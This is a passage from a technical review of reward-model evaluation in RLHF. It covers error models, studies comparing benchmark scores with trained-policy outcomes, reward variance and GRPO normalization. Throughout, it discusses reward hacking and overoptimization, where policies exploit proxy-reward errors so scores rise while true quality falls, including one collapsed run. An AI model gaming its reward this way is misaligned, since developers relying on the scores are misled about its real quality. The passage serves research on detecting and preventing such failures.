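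Rise-and-fall curves have appeared repeatedly since 2022. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), calls the pattern remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. The KL divergence at which the fall begins varies much more. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a 2.8-billion-parameter policy was severely overoptimized at a divergence that 1-billion and 6.9-billion versions reached without collapsing. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, while the proxy reward rose. The reported KL divergence was still below 0.01, compared with 0.19 for best-of-2. Training software often reports this figure per token, so the divergence for a whole answer may have been much larger. Even so, the safety of a KL limit in one training run is weak evidence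 that the same limit will be safe in another.

### What accuracy implies if errors are random

The simplest model of a reward model's mistakes treats the score as quality plus random noise,

$$S = Q + \varepsilon,$$

where $Q$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and normally distributed. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between score and quality. Then $\rho^2$ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality:

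$$\rho^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{\operatorname{Var}(Q)+\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

For two answers to the same prompt, the difference in quality and the difference in score are also normal, with the same correlation $\rho$. The reward model ranks the pair correctly when both differences have the same sign. Geometrically, the two differences are the shadows of one random arrow on two lines that meet at an angle of $\arccos\rho$. Because the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, the shadows have opposite signs with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. Accuracy is therefore

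$$1-\frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi} = \frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

The same model predicts the result of a search. The average quality of answers with a given score rises by $\rho^2$ for each extra point of score. So when best-of-N raises the expected score, a share $\rho^2$ of the increase is a real gain in quality and the rest is luck.

| Accuracy | Gain in quality, as a share of the ideal ($\rho$) | Real share of the gain in score ($\rho^2$) |
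|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The best of 32 normally distributed values is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect selector would raise quality by that much. A reward model with 75% accuracy raises it by 1.46 standard deviations, while its scores rise by 2.93. This is a respectable improvement, but only half of what a developer would expect from the scores.

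To use the formula, a tester needs accuracy on random pairs of the policy's answers, because a benchmark of unusually easy or hard pairs gives the wrong $\rho$. Label errors also distort $\rho$. InstructGPT's reward models matched 72.4% of individual labels, which gives a $\rho^2$ of 0.42. If their true accuracy was 83%, as estimated earlier by allowing for labelers' mistakes, $\rho^2$ is 0.74.

Under this noise model, a wider search always helps, but by less and less. The model can explain why gold reward rises less than proxy reward, but not why gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues point this out about their own curves. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses the same noise model and finds reward models that depart from its predictions. The errors of real reward models must therefore break at least one of the noise model's assumptions.

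### When a few errors are enormous

Normally distributed errors become rare very quickly as they get larger, so an answer with an extreme score probably has both high quality and some error in its favor. A heavy-tailed distribution, whose tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, produces huge errors much more often. One huge error is then the most likely explanation for an extreme score, so the score is almost no evidence of quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has a much lighter tail, the average quality of answers above a score threshold approaches the policy's ordinary average as the threshold rises.

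They also prove that a KL penalty may not prevent this in training. Suppose that one answer in a million erroneously scores 1,000, while typical scores are near zero. If a policy learns to write such answers 1% of the time, its average reward rises by about 10, at a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If one answer in ten billion scores 100,000, writing such answers 0.01% of the time gives the same increase, at a divergence of about 0.001. With larger and rarer errors, the policy can reach any average reward with almost no divergence, while nearly all its answers stay the same.

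Best-of-N is less exposed, because it can't make any answer more than N times as likely as before. Selecting a one-in-a-million answer 1% of the time would take about 10,000 samples. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a related limit for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, where the reward from best-of-N can grow only as a power of $\log N$.

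Gui and colleagues work out what happens to best-of-N when quality has an upper limit, as it does when answers are either right or wrong.

| Error in the score | Quality of the pick as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of quality | Keeps rising toward the maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tails), independent | Rises, then levels off below the maximum |
| Student's t (heavy tails), independent | Eventually returns to the average |
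| Normal, but more variable for bad answers | Can fall below the average |

In the simulations, the heaviest-tailed errors always caused a downturn by N = 512. Errors from a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is almost normal, had not caused one by then, although in theory they eventually must. A curve that rises up to the full pool size may therefore still turn down at larger N.

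Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in real reward models. They scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B, an open reward model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also used an optimisation method to search for token sequences with extreme scores. A model that wrote the best one 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. A better search might still find heavy-tailed errors, but heavy tails probably didn't cause the fall in gold reward in the 2022 experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that the errors depended on the quality of the answer.

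### When errors depend on the answer

Normally distributed errors can also ruin a search if they are larger for some answers than for others. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores answers perfectly if their quality is outside the range −1 to 1, but adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of the rest. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so the reward model is unbiased, but nearly all the highest scores go to middling answers with large positive errors. As the search widens, the quality of the pick tends to 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the better answers within the noisy range are more likely to reach an extreme score. The example still shows a search failing, since about one answer in six has a quality above 1 and a very wide search will almost never pick one of them.

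The damage is worse if the reward model is least consistent on bad answers. When Gui and colleagues simulated errors of this kind, a wide search yielded worse answers than random selection. One reward model whose curve turned down was 83% accurate.

Yano and colleagues give a formula for roughly when the fall sets in. Suppose that the scores of right and wrong answers are both normal, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about $N^\star$ answers, where

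$$\log N^\star = \frac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^{2}.$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviation is 1 for right answers and 1.2 for wrong ones, pairwise accuracy is 74% and $N^\star$ is about 270,000, far more answers than anyone would sample. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.4 instead, accuracy is 72% and $N^\star$ is about 23. A fixed test would hardly distinguish these two reward models.

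The condition for an eventual fall in accuracy seems to be common. Yano and colleagues used six leading reward models, including four from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, to score sets of 10,000 answers to mathematics and programming problems. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. As the sample grew, it became more likely to contain a right answer, but best-of-N accuracy often improved slowly, levelled off or declined.

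At the sample sizes developers normally use, declines are rarer. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on the five subjects in Frick and colleagues' benchmark, with up to 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all in programming, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, peaked at N = 2 and had lost 6 points by N = 32. Three others got worse from the first extra answer, and two of those lost about 17 points. These reward models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rate may differ for current ones.

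The team then examined whether a tester could have predicted these failures. For each combination, they used half of the prompts to choose a limit on N and the other half to check whether the limit helped. It clearly did in nine of 130 trials. The average quality of the top-scoring answers identified these cases almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.983 (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Ordinary ranking accuracy did about as well on these real reward models, with an AUC of 0.972, although the simulated reward model with 83% accuracy shows that ranking accuracy can miss such a failure.

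## Do test scores predict the trained model?

Developers usually pick a reward model by its test score, because training a policy with every candidate takes too much compute. Three groups tested this practice in 2024 and 2025 by training policies with many reward models and comparing the results with the scores. They reported correlations ranging from 0.87 to below zero, and most of that disagreement comes from differences in study design. Test scores reliably identify very bad reward models, and they predict the results of best-of-N fairly well. Among decent reward models, however, the scores have predicted the results of reinforcement learning poorly.

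### Ten reward models with reversed labels

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model on about 105,000 preference pairs, reversing a different share of the labels for each to control its faults. Each model served as the gold standard for the other nine, the proxies, which gives 90 combinations of gold and proxy. They measured a proxy's accuracy by how often it agreed with the gold model on answer pairs from the original RewardBench.

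The researchers optimised a Llama 3 policy with 8 billion parameters against each reward model in two ways. One was best-of-N with N = 1,280. The other was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with no KL penalty. Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's average gold reward, $\pi_0$ for the starting policy, and $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\pi_{\text{gold}}$ for the policies optimised against the proxy and the gold model. The outcome is the share of the possible gain that the proxy delivers:

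$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}})-J(\pi_0)}.$$

If optimising against the gold model raises the average gold reward from 0 to 2, and optimising against the proxy raises it to 1.5, the share is 0.75 and the policy regret is the remaining 0.25.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy still produced quite different policies. The PPO figure is also less certain than it looks, because the paper's later comparison of KL penalties gives 0.48 for the same reward models with no penalty. A moderate penalty raised the correlation to 0.67, but the most accurate reward model then produced the best policy less often.

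Calibration error was a poor predictor, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. It compares how often a reward model is right with the probability implied by its score gap under the Bradley–Terry model. The weak correlations are not very surprising, because doubling every score changes the calibration error but not which answers best-of-N picks.

Testing with five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for accuracy from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Other ranking measures reached 0.68 and 0.69. These gains are small, and some came from having more data. When the team held the number of human comparisons fixed, extra answers per prompt still helped for best-of-N but made no significant difference for PPO.

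The choice of prompts mattered more. Accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with the best-of-N outcome on mathematics prompts, while the correlation for accuracy on programming pairs was only 0.24. Under PPO, however, accuracy on mathematics pairs barely predicted the mathematics outcome (0.15). The team suggests that different kinds of prompts influence one another during training.

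How well the test predicted results also depended on which answers it compared. The most predictive pairs had a middling answer and a poor one for best-of-N, but a very good answer and a middling one for PPO. This is probably because PPO training pushes the policy further, so the reward model then has to rank good answers. Taking the test answers from the policy did not consistently improve the predictions.

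The design favors accuracy in one respect, because randomly reversing labels makes reward models differ in how noisy they are, whereas real reward models also differ in what they are biased toward. All ten also shared a base model and a set of prompts. The 90 combinations come from only ten reward models, so they are not independent results.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues used each of nine popular, high-scoring reward models to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each of 8,000 prompts, the base model wrote 16 answers. The answer that the reward model scored highest became the chosen answer, and one at a randomly selected rank became the rejected answer. They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses a fixed set of preference pairs and doesn't score new answers during training. Over six days in September 2024, visitors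 to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 blind votes on the resulting models. The table gives each model's Arena score relative to the base model's 1178 points.

| Reward model used in training | Points above or below the base model | 95% interval for the score, on the same scale |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | +38 | +28 to +48 |
| Athene-RM-8B | +31 | +21 to +41 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | +26 | +16 to +34 |
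| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | +22 | +13 to +31 |
| ArmoRM | +11 | +3 to +20 |
| None (the base model) | 0 | −10 to +9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −2 | −12 to +7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −5 | −15 to +4 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | −5 | −15 to +4 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | −6 | −15 to +2 |

Four of the nine trained models scored below the base model they started from. Training had no visible benefit for those four, but the votes don't show that it made them worse, because most of each model's interval lies inside the base model's. ArmoRM's interval also overlaps the base model's, so only four reward models clearly helped. Even the best of them helped modestly, since its 38-point lead over the base model on the Arena's scale means winning about 55% of the votes.

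RewardBench rank correlated negatively with these scores. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes was the best predictor, and the headline correlation for the team's own benchmark is 0.77. The correlation reached 0.80 when the team judged each reward model by its weakest prompt categories instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain, which is plausible for reinforcement learning but less so for DPO, where the reward model never scores the new answers the policy learns to write.

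How well a reward model ranked 20 language models predicted almost nothing about the quality of the policy trained with it. Frick, Li and colleagues' *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a web summary of the study, reports that on hard prompts Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 models almost exactly as voters did (a rank correlation of 0.95) but matched individual votes only 57% of the time, the lowest figure in the table. The policy trained with it was no better than the base model. DPO learns from individual pairs, so errors that average out in a ranking of models still end up in the training data.

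Nine reward models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. A correlation of 0.77 from nine cases has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, so it can't be distinguished from 0.80. If the true correlation were zero, a result anywhere between −0.67 and 0.67 would be unsurprising. A single model can also change a correlation substantially. Average accuracy on the benchmark's checkable answers has a correlation of 0.60 with the Arena scores in the table, but leaving out Athene-RM-70B lowers it to 0.33. The team also compared many measures across many domains, and the highest of many noisy correlations tends to overstate the true one.

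### 113 reward models and 17 training runs

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform in both of their uses. For best-of-N, each of 113 reward models picked one of 16 answers that an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model wrote to each prompt from seven standard benchmarks. The average quality of the picks correlated with the RewardBench 2 score at 0.87. Scores in the factuality domain were the most predictive.

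Using Tulu made the benchmark more predictive. The team also tried stronger models, but more of the 16 answers from those models were right, so the reward model's choice mattered less. The benchmark would therefore probably be less predictive for a developer whose policy already does well on the target tasks.

For training, the team ran PPO on the same Tulu model with 17 of its own reward models and averaged the results over nine tasks. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1. Nine reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.7 raised that average to between 59.5 and 60.7. Three very poor reward models, with scores of 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1, brought it to 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0, respectively. The other five had a different base model from the policy's or had trained on different prompts. Their test scores were some of the highest, from 65.6 to 72.9, but their policies reached only 54.5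 to 58.5.

The correlation between test score and outcome therefore depends heavily on which runs are included. The table gives values calculated from the published results. "Matched" reward models have the same origins as the policy and were trained on the prompts used in PPO.

| Reward models included | Number | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| All except the three very poor ones | 14 | 0.66 | −0.72 |
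| Matched | 12 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Matched, except the three very poor ones | 9 | 0.72 | −0.26 |

The correlation between test scores and the trained model's performance changes from 0.72 to −0.72 when three reward models that no developer would use are left out. Across the same 14 reward models, the test score still predicts best-of-N performance.

The differences among the nine good matched runs may be mostly chance. Two of those reward models had the same base model, data and listed settings, yet their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3, a gap two-thirds as large as the range across all nine. The team also reported the best checkpoint from each run, across several settings. This is a reasonable way to measure what a reward model can achieve, but it would hide a policy that improved and then collapsed.

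### When reward model and policy have different origins

Malik and colleagues concluded from the five mismatched runs that a reward model for reinforcement learning should come from the same line of models as the policy. Their cleanest evidence is a comparison of reward models that differ only in their base. Trained on the Tulu preference data with identical settings, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 69.4 on RewardBench 2, and two built on the Tulu policy's own starting model scored about 60. But the policy scored only 56.4 when trained with the Llama-based reward model, compared with 59.5 and 60.3 with the Tulu-based ones. When the reward models were trained on a larger mixture of data, the policy scored 54.5 and 55.8 with two Llama-based ones and 60.4 with a Tulu-based one. The gap remained when the team repeated the Llama-based runs with a weaker KL penalty.

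Different training prompts had a smaller effect. Two Tulu-based reward models trained only on the Skywork preference data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, reached 57.0 and 58.5.

Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct descend from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training. If that difference is enough to cause a loss of four or five points, comparing reward models from unrelated families could be even less informative. Nobody has a tested explanation for the effect. Reward models slightly favor answers from their own family, but this bias seems too weak to account for it. The three Llama-based reward models were also the best of the 17 at picking answers in best-of-16, so they could judge the starting policy's answers well. The problem therefore arose after training had begun to change the policy.

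This result comes from only three reward models and one policy. The team didn't try the reverse arrangement, a Llama Instruct policy with a Tulu-based reward model, which would show whether the mismatch itself makes the policy worse or whether Llama-based reward models train worse policies in general. The votes collected by Frick and colleagues don't show the same pattern. In that experiment, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B produced no gain even though it shares its origins with the policy, while InternLM2-7B-Reward, which comes from another family, produced a clear gain. DPO may be less sensitive to origins because the reward model only has to rank answers from the untrained policy, much as in best-of-N.

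Malik and colleagues advise using the data and settings of a high-scoring reward model to train one's own base model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Correlations shrink when everyone in the comparison is similar. Suppose that test score and outcome have a correlation of $r$ across a wide range of reward models, and that a tester then looks only at a group whose scores are $u$ times as spread out. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation in the narrower group is

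$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}.$$

For the 12 matched PPO runs, $r$ is 0.88. Dropping the three very poor reward models cuts the spread of scores to about 0.31 of its original size, so the formula gives 0.51 for the remaining nine runs, but the actual value is −0.26. Nine runs are too few to rule out a modest positive correlation, but the relationship is clearly not linear, because the outcome levels off once a reward model is good enough. Frick and colleagues deliberately chose reward models from the top of RewardBench, where the range of scores was narrow and developers had the most reason to tune their models to the test. Wen and colleagues deliberately used a wide range.

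A reward model that scores much higher than another on a test also tends to train a better policy. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes its verdicts against a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. On a fixed test of science answers, the written verdicts scored 0.61 for agreement with GPT-4o's labels and the classifier scored 0.84. Using the written verdicts as the reward raised a policy's rubric score from 0.23 to 0.59, and using the classifier raised it to 0.64.

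But a narrow range of scores can't explain everything. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026), the most thorough replication so far, used 13 reward models chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. Each was used to train four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with the reinforcement learning algorithm RLOO, and every run was repeated three times. ArmoRM served as the gold reward model. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 for every policy and was negative in some settings. Variants of accuracy that discount harmless errors usually did somewhat better, but their correlations also stayed below 0.4 and were negative in some settings. Trends were similar with RewardBench 2 as the test, with another gold model, and with a GPT model judging the policies' answers. The policies had at most 3 billion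 parameters, so larger ones might behave differently, but the repeated runs and several policies make this stronger evidence about reinforcement learning than the 17 earlier runs.

How well test scores predict the trained model therefore depends largely on the algorithm. In best-of-N, the reward model chooses among answers from an unchanged policy, which is close to what a fixed test measures. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy's answers, so a test on the original ones covers less and less of what the reward model has to score.

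How well a test predicts the trained model's performance also depends on how that performance is measured. Chatbot Arena votes are easier to predict from other Chatbot Arena votes than from a test of correct reasoning. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, accuracy on votes became slightly less predictive, while accuracy on checkable answers predicted as well as before. The nine tasks in the PPO runs mostly reward correct answers, so their results are weak evidence of which policy people would enjoy using.

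The same training run can count as a success or a failure depending on the measure, so whether a benchmark picks the better judge can depend on what the policy is for. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 policy with each of two judges: the untrained Qwen3-8B model and a version of it trained to reach the right verdicts. The training raised the judge's score on a pairwise form of RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%. The policy trained with the more accurate judge did better on WildBench, a test of everyday requests (84.3 against 79.4), but worse on a 2025 mathematics competition (58.3 against 64.8).

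That study also shows how much one failed run can change a correlation. Lai and colleagues report that ordinary accuracy had correlations of 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22 with the policies' average results on the three tests. One policy, trained with a judge called RRM-32B, had collapsed while its reward kept rising. The other six policies in the published results give correlations of 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65. Accuracy therefore ordered the successful judges fairly well, but it did not single out RRM-32B, which scored within a point of a successful judge on all three tests. A developer would probably care more about detecting that failure than about ordering the other judges.

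Smaller replications add little evidence. Ma and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N and 0.37 with PPO for their test of personal preferences, and between 0.03 and 0.14 for two older tests. These values are all multiples of 1/35, as they would be if six reward models were ranked, and with only six, even a correlation of 0.8 could be due to chance. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-N results, against 0.63 for RewardBench 2. That small difference is weak support for building a specialised test. The best-of-N results were also scored by how closely the wording of the chosen replies resembled a counsellor's, which is a rather weak measure of good counselling.

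### Validating a benchmark on one's own pipeline

How well test scores predict the trained model depends on the policy, the algorithm and the goal, so a published correlation is only a starting point. A developer who chooses reward models often enough to justify the expense can measure the correlation on a small version of their own pipeline.

1. Fix the policy, prompts, algorithm and KL penalty, and decide how to measure the outcome. Use a measure that doesn't share its labels with the benchmark, such as fresh human comparisons or tasks with checkable answers, and keep separate results for each kind of task.

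2. Pick about a dozen reward models that are realistic candidates. With fewer, even a true correlation of 0.6 is hard to tell from zero, and deciding which of two benchmarks predicts better usually takes many more. Include some built on the policy's own base model and some that are not. Add one deliberately bad reward model to check that the experiment can detect a difference, but leave it out of the correlation.

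3. Score every candidate on the benchmark and on a set of answers to one's own prompts, with several answers per prompt. Run best-of-N too, since it needs no training and can rule out the worst candidates. It can't replace the training runs, as the Llama-based reward models showed.

4. Train with each reward model at least three times. If $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance in outcome between reward models, $\sigma_S^2$ the variance between repeated runs and $k$ the number of repeats, even a perfect benchmark can be expected to reach a correlation of only about

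$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_S^2/k}}.$$

When the variance between repeated runs equals the variance between reward models, this limit is 0.71 with one run per reward model and 0.87 with three. In that case a better benchmark won't help much, and the developer may as well choose the cheapest decent candidate.

5. Compare the policies at the same fixed points in training, including the last one, as well as at their best checkpoints. A reward model that looks good only at its best checkpoint needs a reliable signal for when to stop.

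6. Calculate what choosing by the benchmark would have cost. Shang and colleagues use the percentage of the best available gain that is lost by picking the reward model with the top test score,

$$100\times\frac{R_{\text{best}}-R_{\text{chosen}}}{R_{\text{best}}},$$

where $R_{\text{best}}$ is the largest gain from any of the reward models and $R_{\text{chosen}}$ is the gain from the one picked. In the 17 PPO runs, the best gain was 6.6 points. The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score gained 0.4, a loss of 94%. Choosing only among the nine good matched reward models would have cut the loss to 14%, but picking one of those nine at random would have lost 10% on average. For that pipeline, the useful rule was to match the reward model to the policy and reject the very poor ones, and the benchmark's ordering of the rest was worth nothing.

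7. Confirm the chosen measure on reward models that played no part in choosing it. A developer who tries twenty measures on a dozen reward models will find one that fits well by luck. Repeat the check after changing the base model, the algorithm or the mix of prompts.

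## Why equally accurate reward models train different policies

Accuracy on a test depends only on which answer in each pair scores higher. The results of reinforcement learning also depend on how much higher it scores, how often the policy writes each answer, and how the reward model scores answers that aren't in any test. Two reward models with the same accuracy can differ in all of these, which helps explain why test scores have predicted the results of best-of-N sampling better than those of reinforcement learning.

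### Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps

Suppose that two reward models score the same three answers. One gives them 1, 0 and −1, and the other gives them 0.1, 0 and −0.1. The rankings are identical, so the two reward models have the same accuracy on any test built from these answers. But under the usual KL-penalized reward with penalty weight $\beta$, the policy that earns the most is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

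If the starting policy produces each of the three answers a third of the time and $\beta$ is 1, the first reward model gives them weights of 2.72, 1 and 0.37, so the trained policy produces the best answer 67% of the time (2.72/4.09). The second reward model gives them weights of 1.11, 1 and 0.90, so the trained policy produces the best answer only 37% of the time.

Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 would bring the second policy to 67% as well, so a difference in overall scale is easy to correct. It is harder to correct a reward model that separates answers well on some prompts and barely at all on others, because every prompt shares the same $\beta$.

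### Low reward variance slows training

The formula describes where training ends up if it runs for long enough. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how long it takes to get anywhere. The quantity that matters in their analysis is the reward variance,

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

which is the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt. In the example it is 0.67 for the first reward model and 0.0067 for the second. Answers that the policy rarely writes hardly affect it. A reward model can therefore separate excellent answers from terrible ones on a benchmark and still have a low reward variance, if it gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes.

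PPO, RLOO and most other algorithms used in RLHF are policy gradient methods. Roughly speaking, they push each answer up or down in proportion to its probability times the difference between its score and the policy's average score. When all the likely answers score close to the average, every push is small. The pushes could in principle grow quickly once training starts, but Razin and colleagues prove that they don't. If $V$ is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

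$$V^{-1/3}.$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum training time tenfold. This minimum applies to the gold reward as well as to the proxy, and it does not depend on accuracy. Because it is only a lower limit, training can still be slow when the variance is high. But *MMR1* (2025) shows that for REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, the expected improvement in the training reward is at least proportional to a prompt's reward variance, though quality may not improve with it.

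Razin and colleagues also prove that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly, and another that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly but trains it fast. The accurate one ranks all the answers correctly but gives them nearly identical scores. The inaccurate one gives a single good answer a score of 1 and ranks the others wrongly with scores near zero, so the policy moves quickly to the good answer. This is an existence proof, and such reward models are unlikely to arise in practice. It also assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each answer. The general version of the theorem, which is more relevant to real reward models, shows that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly.

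The same reasoning implies that the best reward model depends on the policy. A reward model that gives one good answer a high score and every other answer the same low score is useful for a policy that sometimes writes that answer, but nearly useless for one that never does. This might explain why Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models were so good at best-of-16, which uses only the ranking of answers, but trained the Tulu policy poorly. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. Testing this explanation would require measuring the reward variance in those runs.

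### Experiments with seven rewards

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, with ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labeled by ArmoRM. The five differed in the share of prompts whose answers were sampled from the policy. Answers to the other prompts came from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset. The sixth reward was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which doesn't change how it ranks answers to the same prompt, and the seventh was ArmoRM unchanged.

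| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

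The shrunken version of ArmoRM raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the proxies raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself, even though every proxy misranked at least a third of the pairs of answers from the policy. With longer training, though, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence.

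Across the first six rewards in the table, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward after one pass through the data. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The negative correlations are weak evidence about ordinary reward models because, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge, one of the six was built to be accurate but train policies slowly. Reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rank the other five in the same order, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Those five do show that a test on other models' answers can be misleading, since the reward model with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback answers had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own answers and the lowest variance. Razin and colleagues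 found that reward models of this kind trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

A second experiment trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, which scored from 65.4 to 90.9 on the original RewardBench. The reward model that raised gold reward the most differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, had the highest reward variance for every policy, so a developer selecting by variance alone would always have chosen it. Policies trained with it gained the most on the reward it assigns, but it was too inaccurate for this to produce the largest gain in gold reward.

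### What normalization changes

Reward variances are comparable only on a common scale, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variance by 100 without adding information. Razin and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 500 prompts, then shifted and rescaled each reward model's scores to give all 5,000 a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This total is the sum of the variance among answers to the same prompt, which is the reward variance in the table, and the variance between the prompts' average scores. For ArmoRM, about a quarter of the total is variance among answers to the same prompt.

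Variation in a reward model's average score from prompt to prompt doesn't help train the policy, but it still increases the standard deviation that the scores are divided by. When this variation is large, normalization leaves smaller gaps between the scores of responses to the same prompt, which may account for some of ArmoRM's slow start.

The team checked this on a smaller policy by rescaling each reward model to have the same average variance within prompts. The variance figures from before the rescaling still predicted training speed. Average variance therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the rescaling had made it equal. How evenly the variance is distributed over the prompts probably matters too. Under either kind of scaling, the shrunken ArmoRM gives almost no signal on half of its prompts.

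GRPO, a widely used policy gradient method, normalizes scores separately for each prompt. It samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This makes the scores (1, 0, −1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1) identical, so a reward model with small gaps between its scores is no longer at a disadvantage.

Dividing a group's rewards by their standard deviation enlarges small gaps, which are often noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as a true value plus random error. If the answers in a group are about equally good, most of the spread is error, and the division magnifies it to the size of a real difference. Dropping the division improved results when scores were dense and noisy, and made little difference for mathematics answers that a program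 marked right or wrong. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The division makes the gaps the same size in both groups. Training without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak.

Dropping the division can also badly hurt training. In *GDPO* (2026), a small Qwen model learned to call software tools from two rewards, one for correct calls and one for correct formatting. With ordinary GRPO, 76% of its outputs had the right format. Without the division, 0% did, while accuracy hardly changed. The better choice seems to depend on how noisy the scores are and how many rewards the developer combines. A reward model's variance before normalization may differ from the variance in the rewards the policy is trained on, so a tester should measure it after applying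 the normalization that the training run will use.

### Some errors do more harm than others

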